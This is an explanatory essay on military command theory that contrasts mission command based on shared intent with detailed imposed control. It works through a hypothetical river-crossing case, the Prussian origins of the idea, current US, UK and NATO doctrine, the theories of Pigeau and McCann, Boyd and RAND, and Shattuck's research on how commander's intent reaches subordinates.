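# Command as shared intent and trust, or as imposed control

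## Two meanings of command

Command is the authority and activity of deciding what an armed force, or any other organisation, is to do. People who study it disagree about what the activity consists of. In one view, a commander imposes control by giving detailed orders, watching how subordinates carry them out and correcting departures. In another, a commander creates a purpose that subordinates share and trusts them to choose how to pursue it. A third view holds that the right degree of control depends on the situation. The debate began in the military and, in its modern form, is about two hundred years old. The underlying problem arises wherever someone who knows the purpose has to act through people who can see things that he or she cannot.

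### The bridge

In a hypothetical case, a company of about 120 soldiers sets out at dusk. Its brigade of several thousand must be across a river by dawn, and the company's task is to hold the bridge so that the brigade can cross. At ten in the evening the captain reaches the river and finds the bridge destroyed. A patrol then finds an unguarded ford two kilometres upstream.

Suppose the captain carries a detailed order. It fixes the route, the time of arrival, a position for each platoon, the radio report due at each stage, and an instruction to stay until relieved. All of these instructions depend on the bridge still standing, and the order contains nothing about fords or why the bridge matters. The captain can therefore only dig in around the ruin, report the loss and wait. The wait may be short if the radio works and the brigade staff respond quickly, but if the radio is dead, the company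 guards the ruined bridge all night.

An order built around intent would be shorter. The brigade must be on the far bank by dawn to block the road behind the enemy, and the company is to hold the bridge so that the brigade can cross. Nobody is to go east of a certain track, because friendly artillery will be firing there. The captain would choose the method. Although the company can no longer hold the bridge, it can still help the brigade cross, so the captain would secure the ford, mark the approaches and send word back.

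Advocates of the intent-based order would tell the story this way, but it is a little too favorable to that kind of order. If the brigade has 900 vehicles and the bridge carries two a minute, the crossing takes seven and a half hours, which just fits between ten o'clock and dawn at six. If the ford carries only one vehicle every two minutes, 240 are across by dawn, a little over a quarter of the brigade. That could be most of a success or the start of a disaster, depending on how much force the road block needs, which the captain may not know. The brigade staff may also already have engineers with pontoons on their way to the old bridge site, where the good roads are. In that case, the captain should have followed the instruction to stay put.

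The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) gives fairly exact guidance for this situation. The captain should ask whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the move furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, the captain should call first and recommend the ford. If nobody answers, or the chance is about to pass, the captain should go. If the captain can't decide between calling and acting, the Army prefers acting, provided the action stays within the intent. Both captains therefore start with the same call if the radio works, and their orders differ most when it doesn't.

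### What the words mean

In mission command, the superior states the purpose and limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. In detailed command, the superior also prescribes the method and corrects departures from it. Both use some control, meaning the structures, procedures, monitoring and correction that keep action within set limits. For example, an intent-based order may still forbid anyone to cross a certain track.

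Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, often with an outline of method, meant to guide action when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army wants commanders to write it themselves, in no more than a brief paragraph, and wants soldiers two levels down to remember it. A company is two levels below a brigade, so the brigade commander should have written the intent with readers like the captain at the river in mind. When the captain acts independently at the ford, departing from the plan but staying within the intent and its limits, the Army calls this disciplined initiative. The Army requires such initiative as well as permitting it.

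The official definitions of command and control are less helpful, because each depends on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) reproduces NATO's current definitions. Command is the authority that a member of the armed forces holds "for the direction, coordination, and control of military forces". Control is the authority that a commander exercises "over part of the activities of subordinate organizations", or of organisations normally outside the command, and it includes responsibility for carrying out orders.

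Two Canadian defence scientists, Pigeau and McCann, made this complaint in 2002 about NATO's 1988 glossary. *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* found that the definition of command used the word control, that the definition of control used concepts from the definition of command, and that the definition of "command and control" was a longer restatement of the one for control. The paper proposed new definitions built on human creativity and will. NATO's current wording is still circular. The more important problem here is that both definitions describe a kind of authority, which an officer can hold while writing either of the captain's two orders.

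### From Jena to NATO

The usual history begins in October 1806, when Napoleon's armies beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. A group of Prussian officers, including Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and Carl von Clausewitz, set out to learn why. *Understanding mission command* (Sharpe and Creviston, 2015), which draws on other people's histories, reports that the reformers concluded the French moved faster because Napoleon passed on his intentions and his reasons, and because the French army tolerated initiative in junior officers. Under the Prussian field service regulation of 1837, an officer who could not execute an order was to "seek to act in line with the intention behind it", which covers the captain at the broken bridge. The lesson was not obvious or quickly learned, since the regulation came thirty years after Jena, when all three reformers were dead.

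Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, supplied the theory. He argued that no plan holds with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force, because each large engagement creates a new situation. He also argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up with more tasks than he can finish. The point about overload would hold even for a commander with a perfect view of the field. These ideas spread while Prussia fought Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the German drill regulation of 1888 codified them. The practice became known as Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics". The U.S. Army claims it as the root of its own doctrine, but the Army's brief history misdates the 1806 battle of Jena to 1809 and is best read as a claim of ancestry.

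Many German officers disliked the practice. Its opponents, known as the Normaltaktiker, wanted a standard form of attack that every unit would drill. They wanted this because breech-loading rifles had forced infantry to spread out, and a dispersed company might break up before it reached the enemy if each lieutenant interpreted the mission in his own way.

The modern vocabulary of command as control came from engineering after 1945. Cybernetics, the theory of feedback that the mathematician Norbert Wiener set out in 1948, describes devices that measure an outcome, compare it with a goal and act to reduce the difference, as a household thermostat does. Pigeau and McCann regard such loops as only one part of military control, which also includes rules of engagement, military law, organisation and equipment. The loop still appears in current doctrine, where the U.S. Army explains control as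 comparing the actual situation with the desired end state and deciding whether the plan needs adjusting to reconcile them.

Pigeau and McCann also believe that the phrase "command and control" dates only from the 1960s, when computers arrived. Their evidence is the historian Alan English's observation that Field Marshal Slim gave an entire lecture on higher command in 1952 without using the word "control", but one lecture is weak support for a claim about how the military as a whole spoke. The idea that technology encouraged the habit of control is more plausible. The historian Martin van Creveld described how a company commander in a firefight in Vietnam could have his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling above him in helicopters, one above another.

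The idea of ordering by purpose was old in the United States. The Army's Field Service Regulation of 1905 advised officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take long to arrive or when its writer could not foresee the conditions. In the 1970s, though, the Army became more centralised in practice, and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 strengthened the case for giving more power to the commander on the spot. In 1982 the Army added commander's intent to its main operations manual, FM 100-5, using Auftragstaktik as the model.

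Thirty years later the Army went further and replaced "command and control" with "mission command" as its general term. This caused confusion because the new term covered a philosophy, a staff function and a system of people and equipment, and in practice it often meant what "command and control" had meant before. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) announced that the 2019 manual corrected this by bringing back the old phrase and using "mission command" only for the approach.

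NATO also lists mission command among the tenets of joint operations in Edition F of *AJP-01*, the current edition of its highest-level doctrine.

### Doctrine in force in 2026

Mission command is official policy in all three bodies of doctrine. The 2019 US manual still appears to be in force, but the best evidence for this is weak. It comes from an unofficial draft list by the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), a group at US Army Europe and Africa. The most recently revised publication of this class on that list is a different one, on operations, from March 2025. The British government still listed the sixth edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine (JDP 0-01)* in August 2026. That edition keeps mission command as a tenet beside the "manoeuvrist approach", which means attacking an enemy's cohesion and will in preference to grinding down his forces. The UK Ministry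 of Defence's *UK Land Power* (2023) adds a third tenet for land forces, combined arms.

The newest text is Edition D of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, which replaced Edition C in August 2025 and revised the material on mission command. Britain issued its own version, with national additions, in January 2026.

Ryan Orsini, a US Army officer, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* that his service preaches mission command but increasingly practises detailed command. He blames a cultural taste for technology and efficiency, and the better view of events that higher headquarters now have. If he is right, many officers in headquarters favour detailed command even though few people defend it in print, so the case for it deserves a proper explanation.

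### The case for control

River crossings are a good case for imposed control. The U.S. Army is committed to mission command, but it lists the "wet gap crossing" among the operations that may need more detailed coordination and more centralised control, along with breaching obstacles and landing troops by helicopter. Hundreds of vehicles, with engineers, artillery and air defence, must use the same few metres of riverbank in the right order, and they are a target while they queue. A captain who moves the crossing two kilometres upstream changes the timetable of every unit behind him. Even if the new site is better, the change can leave vehicles stuck under shellfire.

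Control also restrains subordinates. Suppose the far bank at the ford belongs to a village where diplomats agreed a truce that evening. The captain does not know about the truce, and the written intent does not forbid the move. Orsini, who generally favours mission command, describes this danger: a unit can follow its original guidance and win locally, yet damage the larger aim because it does not know what has changed higher up. He thinks the risk is greatest where clear communication and political capital are scarce. This ought to trouble advocates of shared intent, because the dead radio that makes the captain's initiative valuable also keeps news of the truce from reaching the ford.

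Accountability is another argument for control. In American doctrine, a commander may delegate authority but never responsibility. A brigade commander who will have to answer for soldiers drowned at the ford has a fair claim to decide whether anyone enters the water. Defenders of mission command agree that the commander remains responsible, but they deny that commanders must make a decision themselves to be accountable for it. Because responsibility stays with the commander, the U.S. Army expects commanders to check on subordinates even when they work under mission orders.

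### The case for shared intent

The first consideration is speed. If a captain's report goes from company to battalion to brigade, the decision returns the same way, and each of the four steps takes twenty minutes, the company loses an hour and twenty minutes. In that time, forty vehicles can cross the ford. Meanwhile, the brigade commander is also hearing from every other captain with a problem. U.S. Army doctrine rests on the premise that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with the number of them.

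The captain also has knowledge that is hard to pass on to the staff. He can wade in and feel whether the riverbed is gravel or mud. A staff officer can ask about the mud over the radio, but only if he thinks to, and the same is true of the many other things that might be wrong with a ford at night.

Communication links also fail. Daniels (2025), in *Mission Command*, calls the constant connection of the campaigns after 2001 a luxury that future battlefields will not allow, and he thinks that officers who assume more information means they need to decide centrally are preparing to lose. He presents no data, and his argument relies on a forecast of jamming and disruption. But even a modest amount of disruption would support his argument, because a force that can act only on instruction stops when it no longer receives instructions.

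A less familiar argument for mission command is that officers have to learn initiative before they need it. The U.S. Army warns commanders not to expect initiative in operations from subordinates who have never practised it. Training for initiative still leaves an army able to impose a strict timetable on a river crossing, and it prepares officers to improvise when radios fail, which training only for obedience does not. This is a reason to make mission command the default even if tight control turns out to suit many operations. Orsini similarly argues that the Army may not always want to practise mission command but has to keep the ability. He also warns that heavy control, once it becomes a habit, erodes the trust that this ability depends on, so switching back and forth can weaken it.

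### The case for "it depends"

The third view also appears in the official definition of its rival, mission command. The U.S. Army describes mission command as an approach that favours subordinates' decisions and decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation". The factors it says should determine the degree of control include the enemy, the need for synchronisation, the level of risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, unit cohesion, training, trust and shared understanding. A pursuit, for example, requires less control than a river crossing.

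This is sensible but hard to refute as it stands, because the list carries no weights. Two competent brigade commanders could apply it to the night at the river and reach opposite conclusions. One could favour control because the crossing needs synchronisation, while the other could favour latitude because the captain is well trained and the radio may not work. "It depends" will not be a theory until someone can show which considerations dominate, and when.

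### Three questions in one quarrel

Much of the argument goes round in circles because people who seem to disagree are answering different questions.

One question is what command is. This is a conceptual question, so no battle can settle it. Pigeau and McCann, and before them the American air force officer John Boyd, tried to answer it by redefining the terms. A good definition picks out something real and helps people think.

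Which style works better is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether the operation is a crossing or a pursuit, how well trained the company is, and whether its radios are working or jammed. How someone defines command also doesn't determine which style they use. The US Army defines command as legal authority but still prefers mission command. Someone who thinks command is essentially the making of a shared purpose can still issue a minute-by-minute timetable for a bridge, because everyone crossing it shares the purpose of avoiding collisions.

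Law, rank and rules of engagement partly determine who has the right and responsibility to decide, and skill alone does not settle it. A brigade commander can admit that a captain would judge a ford better and still reserve the decision, because the captain cannot be held responsible for a truce that nobody told him about. A commander may also be quite sure of the best course but have no right to order it. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that when forces work with civilian agencies and other partners outside the chain of command, a commander may have little or no control and has to rely on influence won through cooperation.

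## Theories of what command is

Four theories try to answer the conceptual question, and each explains in a different way what the captain and the brigade commander are doing on the night of the broken bridge. Some describe command and others recommend a style of it, and the shift from one to the other is often unmarked. They also differ in how far evidence could prove them wrong, which matters because a theory that fits every possible battle can't help anyone choose between the captain's two orders.

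### Command as regulation

The cybernetic feedback loop of goal, sensor, comparison and correction can serve as a theory of command as well as of control. J. S. Lawson drew military command this way in an engineering journal in 1981. In his diagram, a commander senses the environment, processes the information, compares it with a desired state, decides and acts, and the action changes what the commander senses next. In *Command Concepts*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Builder, Bankes and Nordin (1999) remark that the diagram would describe a thermostat equally well.

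The loop works only while its goal still makes sense. Under the detailed order, the goal is a company in position on the bridge. When the captain compares the situation with that goal, he finds that the bridge is gone, and nothing he is allowed to do will bring it back. A thermostat in a house that has lost its roof has the same limit. It can keep the boiler running, but it can't switch to the goal of moving the family to another house.

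The captain with the intent-based order is also in a feedback loop. His goal is to get a brigade across the river by dawn. The missing bridge opens a gap between that goal and the situation, and he narrows it by moving to the ford. So feedback is not in itself a theory of detailed command. Much depends on which goal goes into the loop and who may change it, and in Lawson's diagram someone outside the loop decides both.

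The loop also needs timely reports. Suppose the brigade is using the ford, which takes fifteen vehicles every half hour, and the staff want ten more waiting on the near bank as a reserve. Every half hour they send fifteen vehicles to replace those that will cross, plus or minus whatever would bring the reported queue to ten. With current reports, the queue reaches ten in the first half hour and stays there. But suppose every report is half an hour old. The queue starts empty, so the staff send twenty-five vehicles. Half an hour later ten are waiting, but the report still shows none, so the staff send twenty-five again. Counted every half hour, the queue runs 0, 10, 20, 20, 10, 0, 0, 10, and so on until dawn. The staff have applied a sensible rule correctly, yet at times they have no reserve, and at other times twice as many vehicles as they intended are waiting within reach of enemy artillery.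 They could do better by keeping a tally of vehicles already on the road, but they would then be relying on a forecast of the queue.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby added another limit, the law of requisite variety. Roughly, a regulator can cancel out many kinds of disturbance only if it has many kinds of response. Suppose twelve different things can go wrong at the river, the captain has three prescribed responses, and no response gives the same result for two different mishaps. Even if he always chooses the best response, at least four outcomes remain possible (twelve divided by three), and the brigade wanted one. An article on the idea of control in The Strategy Bridge concludes from Ashby's law that commanders cannot regulate their units in war, because the enemy keeps adapting and no set of controls can keep up. That conclusion is too strong, because a captain who is free to choose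 his method has more responses available, and a traffic plan with one marked lane and no overtaking removes some of the disturbances.

The article is more persuasive about sensors. In Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, American forces concentrated all their available surveillance on one small area, but still underestimated the enemy's strength, got its positions wrong and missed its heavy artillery. People on the ground eventually found the mistakes, but the operation went ahead based on the earlier assessment.

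The feedback loop describes nearly anything that anyone does on purpose, so no evidence could refute it in its general form. A particular model can still be wrong, as a model of the ford would be if the real queue did not swing. Builder and colleagues accept feedback as a sound basis for understanding control, but they object to its picture of the commander as "a prisoner of events" who reacts to what has already happened and therefore always wants more information. Later models add hypotheses and options to the boxes in the loop, but they still have the same standard decision-maker in every box.

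Van Creveld, in a passage that opens the chapter *Command and Control Theory*, argued that an organisation with too little information for its task can only process more information or redesign itself and the task to need less. A theory of command as regulation leads armies to process more. Boyd and the RAND authors wanted armies to need less. Pigeau and McCann thought the engineers had left out the most important part of the subject.

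### Command as creative will

Pigeau and McCann spent a year talking to officers before they defined command. They recall in the foreword to Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008) that the officers liked their command systems but thought them fairly unimportant to success, compared with skills such as motivating people, handling stress and taking responsibility. They came to define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk.

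Control in this sense includes even the chain of command. Command is then the work of inventing the structures and processes, starting and stopping them, and changing them when they no longer fit. Will means purposeful effort. It needs a motive and an opportunity, and in an army opportunity means resources and some freedom to act.

This view has some odd-sounding results. A platoon commander who passes the company commander's order to a sergeant word for word is controlling, since he has created nothing. He would be commanding if he had altered the order to suit the ground. A pilot alone in a single-seat fighter can command even with nobody to give orders to, because he can find his own way to complete the mission. Command does not require rank either. *Redefining Command and Control* (Pigeau and McCann, 2000) quotes a report about a Private Haggard at Dieppe in 1942. With no non-commissioned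 officer leading, he took charge and organised an attack on a position that about fifty enemy soldiers held with four machine guns.

An officer who relays an order unchanged may still be exercising command. Pigeau and McCann count a rifleman's decision to open fire as an act of command because he has to judge whether the conditions are right and whether he is ready to accept responsibility for the shot. A platoon commander may ask himself the same questions about an order, find that it suits his ground exactly, and pass it on unchanged, so a change in wording is only a rough test of whether he thought about the order.

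Their best evidence comes from industrial disputes. In a work-to-rule, employees do only what their written duties require, and production suffers because they normally solve many small problems that no rule covers. As Pigeau and McCann point out, they keep that ability during the dispute and withhold only the motivation. The captain who sits beside the ruined bridge until somebody relieves him behaves like a worker in such a dispute, although he may be desperate to help and lack only the opportunity. Work-to-rule is good evidence that written control is never complete, but weaker evidence for loosening control, because the gaps that workers fill may be small and production may depend mostly on the rules.

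Someone who favours detailed command could object that the theory settles the argument by definition. If the admirable part of the job is called command, the machinery is called control, and control "should always be subordinate to command", as Pigeau and McCann put it, then the case for close supervision is lost before anyone looks at a battle. The objection is right that no battle could refute the definition. Pigeau and McCann also start from the claim that only humans command, which they describe as an assumption.

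But the definition does not rule out imposed control. A brigade commander who works out an ingenious timetable for the crossing, and has everyone follow it to the minute, is expressing creative will. Pigeau and McCann accept that following a procedure is often the best thing a soldier can do, because reinventing an existing solution is inefficient. They also deny that micromanagement is always wrong or that mission command is always right. An advocate of control can therefore adopt both definitions and argue that brigade headquarters should do the creative work before dusk. Pigeau and McCann also recommend that armies foster command in every soldier, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

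### Competency, authority and responsibility

If a private can command, an army has to decide how much command to allow each of its members. Pigeau and McCann deal with this by describing a person's capability for command along three dimensions. Competency covers physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skill. Authority includes the legal power that laws and regulations assign and the personal standing that someone earns among the people around them. Responsibility combines a willingness to answer for that authority with a self-imposed sense of obligation to the mission. A brigade commander can hand a captain a written list of things for which the captain is accountable, but the captain does not have responsibility in this sense until he accepts that accountability.

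Setting competency aside for a moment, authority and responsibility can each be high or low, which gives four conditions.

| Authority | Responsibility | Name | At the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Balanced command, at its maximum | The captain may move to the ford and accepts that he will answer for the result |
| Low | Low | Minimal command, also in balance | A sentry watches the ruined bridge and reports what he sees |
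| Low | High | Ineffectual command | The captain feels bound to get the brigade across but may not leave the bridge |
| High | Low | Dangerous command | The captain may send soldiers into the water and will not answer for those who drown |

Pigeau and McCann use General Roméo Dallaire as their example of ineffectual command. He led the United Nations force in Rwanda in 1994 with a strong sense of responsibility but very little power to act on it. Their examples of dangerous command are mostly abuses of power, but also include automated systems that have authority and cannot accept responsibility.

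Competency determines how much authority and responsibility a person should have. Wide authority and heavy responsibility would overwhelm a new lieutenant, while a seasoned captain with little of either becomes bored and unmotivated. Ideally the three rise together, within a range that Pigeau and McCann call the balanced command envelope. They accept that going slightly outside it can help, as when a temporary promotion pushes someone to learn the job.

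Evidence could count against this theory. If the model is right, captains whose responsibility exceeds their authority should show more strain than captains whose responsibility and authority match. A researcher could measure all three dimensions without knowing how the captains' operations turned out. In 2002 Pigeau and McCann had only begun to collect data, and they left open whether the band is straight or curved. The model is also openly a recommendation to armies about where to put their people.

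The model places each person separately, so it doesn't show whether people are acting on the same plan. On the night at the river, a captain could lead his company to the ford while the engineers took their pontoons to the old bridge, and all of them could still be in perfect balance.

### Explicit and implicit intent

Pigeau and McCann bring in coordination when they define the whole phrase "command and control" as "the establishment of common intent to achieve coordinated action". Their 2002 article left defining the phrase for another occasion, although Curts and Campbell (2006), in *Rethinking Command & Control*, trace the definition to conference papers that Pigeau and McCann gave between 1995 and 1999.

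Common intent has an explicit part and an implicit part. Explicit intent is what people say or write about the mission, including orders, questions and answers. Implicit intent is the unspoken knowledge, expectations and beliefs they bring to it. Pigeau and McCann arrange implicit intent in layers. Personal experience rests on military training and tradition, which rest on the culture in which people grew up. They draw common intent as a pyramid, with explicit intent as the small tip.

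The captain's intent-based order mentions a bridge, a deadline and a track. It contains nothing about marking a ford so that drivers can find it in the dark, or about testing the depth before sending anyone in. The brigade commander wouldn't expect to have to include such instructions, because he and the captain went through the same schools. An officer from another army might act differently on the same order.

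Three Canadian defence scientists, Bryant, Blais and Baranski, warn in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley that this idea can be circular. If good command and control just means establishing common intent, nobody can discover that common intent improves it. They therefore ask for a measure of common intent that is independent of the operation's success. For example, researchers could ask the captain and the brigade commander separately, before dusk, what the company should do if the bridge is down. Over many exercises, they could then see whether pairs who gave the same answer coordinated better.

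Bryant and his co-authors added that such a measure should agree with other measures of shared understanding and should not vary with unrelated things. In 2008 they knew of no established way to study common intent. They also noted that no evidence supported the pyramid's proportions, and that its layers are hard to separate because a culture produces its army and people keep changing their culture.

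### Leadership and appreciation

People who share a lot of implicit intent need to say less to each other. Boyd built his approach on this idea in *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a set of briefing slides last printed in May 1987 and revised until about 1991. He started from a series of American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon, the attempted hostage rescue in Iran and two command exercises. Officials had responded by calling for more sensors, communications and computers, all tied into one giant system. Boyd thought the remedy was what people understand about each other without being told.

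Boyd's loop consists of observation, orientation, decision and action. Orientation is the picture of the world a person builds from heritage, culture, experience and present circumstances. Boyd regarded it as the most important stage because it shapes what a person notices. Unlike two identical thermostats at the same temperature, two captains looking at the same dark water may act differently because one of them has forded rivers before.

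Orientation is best developed before the battle. Boyd's method was to put people with different skills through a variety of situations together, so that each would learn to read the situation and the others. They would form similar mental pictures, and the repetition would build trust. Such a force leaves much of its coordination unspoken, which saves time and gives an enemy less to overhear.

Suppose the captain and the brigade staff have practised crossings together for a year. The captain sends six words, "Bridge down, ford two kilometres upstream." The staff know he will already be marking the banks, and he knows they will look for a second site before committing the whole brigade to the first. A company that had joined the brigade from another army that afternoon would need a page of instructions.

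In this scheme, control means only finding out what is happening, and it should be invisible and not interfere. Boyd then noticed that "control" actually means to regulate or restrain, and "command" means to order or compel. He tried replacing them with "leadership" and "monitoring", then changed "monitoring" to "appreciation", which covers recognising worth as well as perceiving clearly. He thought the briefing itself should be called "Appreciation and leadership".

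Boyd's new terms don't eliminate correction. He borrows from van Creveld the example of an Israeli general, Gavish, who sometimes listened in on his subordinates' radio networks during the war of June 1967. Gavish once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate headquarters. Even if his subordinates didn't know he was listening, they must have noticed the correction. Boyd could attribute it to leadership, which in his scheme interacts with the force to shape it. But leadership would then differ from a well-run regulator largely in how often the general speaks.

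Boyd was openly recommending a style of command. His recommendation rests partly on the claim that people with shared experience can coordinate well with fewer messages, which experiments could refute. He also claimed that a force without implicit bonds ends in paralysis and collapse. Frederick the Great's army looks like a counterexample. According to the article on control in The Strategy Bridge, Frederick centralised both planning and execution and trained his army to excel that way. An admirer of Boyd might answer that Prussian drill was also a shared experience, but if drill counts, it is hard to think of an army without shared experience.

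Boyd also cited Gödel's proof, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics to argue that an organisation which looks inward falls apart. But these results are about formal systems, physical measurement and heat, and they don't imply anything about a headquarters.

People who have learned the same picture also tend to make the same mistakes. If every riverbed in the brigade's exercises was firm gravel, neither the captain nor the staff will think to check for mud.

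### Command as a testable vision

Builder and colleagues place the shared picture in the plan, as a command concept, which they define as "a vision of a prospective military operation" that informs the commander's decisions during the operation. A good concept covers the timing, the ground, the forces, each level's goals and the enemy's aims. It also includes signs that would show the vision is wrong, and a fallback in case it is. Each level's concept fits inside the one above, so a captain's idea of how to hold a bridge should follow from the brigade commander's idea of how to cross the river.

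Taken to its limit, this theory implies that commanders could leave the battlefield before the fighting started if their concept were completely sound and every subordinate had fully understood it. Any information the force needs during the battle is a sign that the concept or its explanation was incomplete. Commanders should pass their concepts down, and subordinates should report anything that undermines those concepts. Most other communication is unnecessary and may do harm by taking up attention.

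On this theory, the news that the bridge is gone is the most valuable message of the night and should go ahead of everything else. The stage-by-stage reports in the detailed order are clutter as long as the company is on schedule. The theory also implies that if anyone failed, it was the brigade commander, who before dusk planned a crossing by bridge and told nobody what to do if the bridge was gone.

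An order that covers every contingency becomes very long and detailed. If five things at the river can each go either way, the commander has to cover thirty-two combinations. Unlike Lawson's commander, who foresees nothing, the ideal commander in the RAND study foresees everything that matters.

The study's clearest case is the Battle of Midway in June 1942. American codebreakers had deduced that a Japanese fleet would attack Midway Island. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded from Hawaii, drew up a plan that described the enemy's forces, routes and timing in great detail. Three American aircraft carriers were to wait northeast of the island, on the flank of the four Japanese carriers he expected from the northwest. He told his admirals to avoid exposing their ships to a stronger force unless they had a good prospect of doing more damage than they suffered.

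On 3 June a search plane reported the enemy's "main body" almost due west of Midway. Nimitz radioed that this was only the landing force and that the striking force would come from the northwest at daylight. An admiral without a concept of the coming battle might have gone after the landing force. The next morning another plane found the Japanese carriers within five miles, five degrees and five minutes of the forecast that Nimitz's intelligence officer had given him. American aircraft wrecked all four carriers that day, and the Americans eventually lost one carrier.

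Midway illustrates the theory well but is a poor test of it. Nimitz had been reading parts of the enemy's coded messages, an advantage few commanders have. Even then, he sent a warning once the enemy was in sight, so he was not relying on the concept alone. Luck also mattered a great deal. Only six of the 41 torpedo planes from the American carriers returned, and none had scored a hit. The dive-bombers arrived late and without coordination, and happened to find the Japanese fighters at low altitude, where they had been fighting off the torpedo planes. If the dive-bombers had come at a worse moment, the same concept might be remembered as a failure.

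It is hard to see what battle could refute this theory as it stands. For each of six battles, Builder and colleagues look for a concept that would have been ideal given the actual events, so they judge the commander's concept with hindsight. A defeat then counts as evidence that the concept was unsound or badly shared. For example, they call Field Marshal Montgomery's plan for Operation Market Garden in 1944 clearly expressed but structurally unsound. They write that history's many other bad cases "do not refute the notion of command concepts".

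The study also classifies its cases inconsistently. According to the summary, General Heinz Guderian had no clearly expressed concept at Sedan in 1940 and relied on doctrine and training, but in the second chapter Sedan is an example of a concept that was "well-developed and fully articulated". An editor assembled the study from years-old draft fragments, which may explain the contradiction. The difference matters because Guderian broke through. If he did so without an expressed concept, shared doctrine and training served in its place, much as Boyd would have predicted.

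The authors present the study as a preliminary search for anything in modern warfare that obviously contradicts the idea, and they propose interviewing living commanders next. They also openly mix description with advice, writing that command concepts "are (or ideally should be)" the essential content of what flows through a command system.

A better test would have judges rate each commander's concept, and how well subordinates understood it, before an exercise. Researchers would then count the messages sent during the exercise. If the highest-rated brigades needed as many messages as the others to perform equally well, that would count against the theory. The researchers would also have to find out why a quiet brigade was quiet, since a captain who sends no messages may have nothing to report or may have a dead radio.

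## How intent passes from commander to subordinate

Boyd, Pigeau and McCann, and the RAND researchers all rely on a purpose that commander and subordinates share, but they offer little evidence on how often a commander's purpose reaches a subordinate. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, tried to find out in the 1990s. He divided the process into four steps. The commander formulates an intent and communicates it, and the subordinate interprets it and carries it out.

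An army can issue poor intent statements for years without noticing, as long as its plans work. If the bridge is standing at ten o'clock, the captain can do his job well without having read the intent. He needs it only when the plan has failed, and by then the situation is no longer the one the brigade commander had in mind when writing it. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes how the subordinate has to use the intent at a different time and in a different context from those in which the commander communicated it.

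Shattuck and his co-author treat military command as one case of a distant supervisor working through people on the spot, as in air traffic control and nuclear power stations. Plans can fail often in such systems. In one field study they cite, technicians working with a computer expert system had to depart from the planned procedure in 78 percent of cases to solve the problem correctly. Research on nuclear plants identified two opposite mistakes. Some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, as a captain would if he guarded the ruined bridge all night. Others improvised without the knowledge they needed to manage their resources, as he would if he led the company to the ford while engineers were bringing pontoons to the old site. A good intent statement should make both mistakes less likely.

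### Writing the intent and sending it down

The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements for a 1993 paper and counted the words in each. The shortest had 21 and the longest 484, with most between 76 and 200. The longest would take more than three minutes to read aloud at an ordinary speaking pace, which is a lot for soldiers two levels down to remember.

Intent statements are long partly because commanders include the method. Shattuck reproduced one by a brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center in California, who took pride in writing clear statements that followed doctrine. It opens with the purpose, to protect the corps and the build-up of friendly forces arriving behind it. Most of the rest assigns tasks. One battalion was to take a particular hill and block a particular corridor, another was to fix and envelop the enemy's advance guard, and artillery, aircraft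 and mines were to force the enemy into the southern approach. A battalion commander who couldn't take the hill would have failed his commander's intent as well as his own task, even if another hill would have served the same purpose.

Later in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked the brigade commander to clarify his unit's mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander pointed to one task and said that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force could not get through. Shattuck thought this was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one, because the battalion commander now knew which task came first and who depended on it. But the remark answered one officer's question during a briefing on the whole plan, so it would have been less useful to anyone who had not heard the rest of the briefing.

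Shattuck and Woods explain the trouble with method by distinguishing a path from a space of solutions. A path is a fixed series of steps, which can include a detour for a breakdown the planners expected, such as an alternative crossing if the bridge is damaged. If something unexpected happens, those steps may no longer apply, and the subordinate needs to know what counts as success and which limits still hold. He can then choose any solution within those limits.

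The commanders who wrote paths into their intent statements were partly doing what the Army had taught them. Although its 1993 operations manual defined intent by purpose and end state and warned that long descriptions of the fight inhibit initiative, officers also learned to include method. When students at two Army schools were asked what intent was, some said it had five elements and others said two. At company level, Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reports that observers at an Army training centre all too often heard lengthy guidance presented as intent, which they could hardly distinguish from the concept of the operation. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* also warns against letting intent shift from explaining why to specifying what and how.

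The Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* recommends cutting the intent to two sentences, one for the critical action and one for the reason. At the river, that might be "Get the brigade across. It has to block the enemy's road by dawn." The captain could remember this under fire, but it omits the ban on crossing the track. A very short intent therefore needs a separate list of limits, and someone has to keep that list from growing until it again dictates how to do the job.

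Even a well-written statement of intent can be misunderstood or changed as it passes down the chain of command. Officers use the same doctrinal word in different senses without noticing. Shattuck found battalion and company commanders who disagreed about what terms meant, and he gives "delay" as an example of a word whose different meanings could lead a subordinate to make the wrong decision. Each level of command also rewrites the order for the level below. If each level preserves the important part 80% of the time, it reaches a soldier two levels down 64% of the time.

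### Thirty-two surprises

Shattuck's experiment followed intent through all four steps with officers who already worked together. It involved four US Army battalions (two armour, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron). Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with his staff. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. The company commanders believed the exercise was practice in writing orders, while the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew it was about intent.

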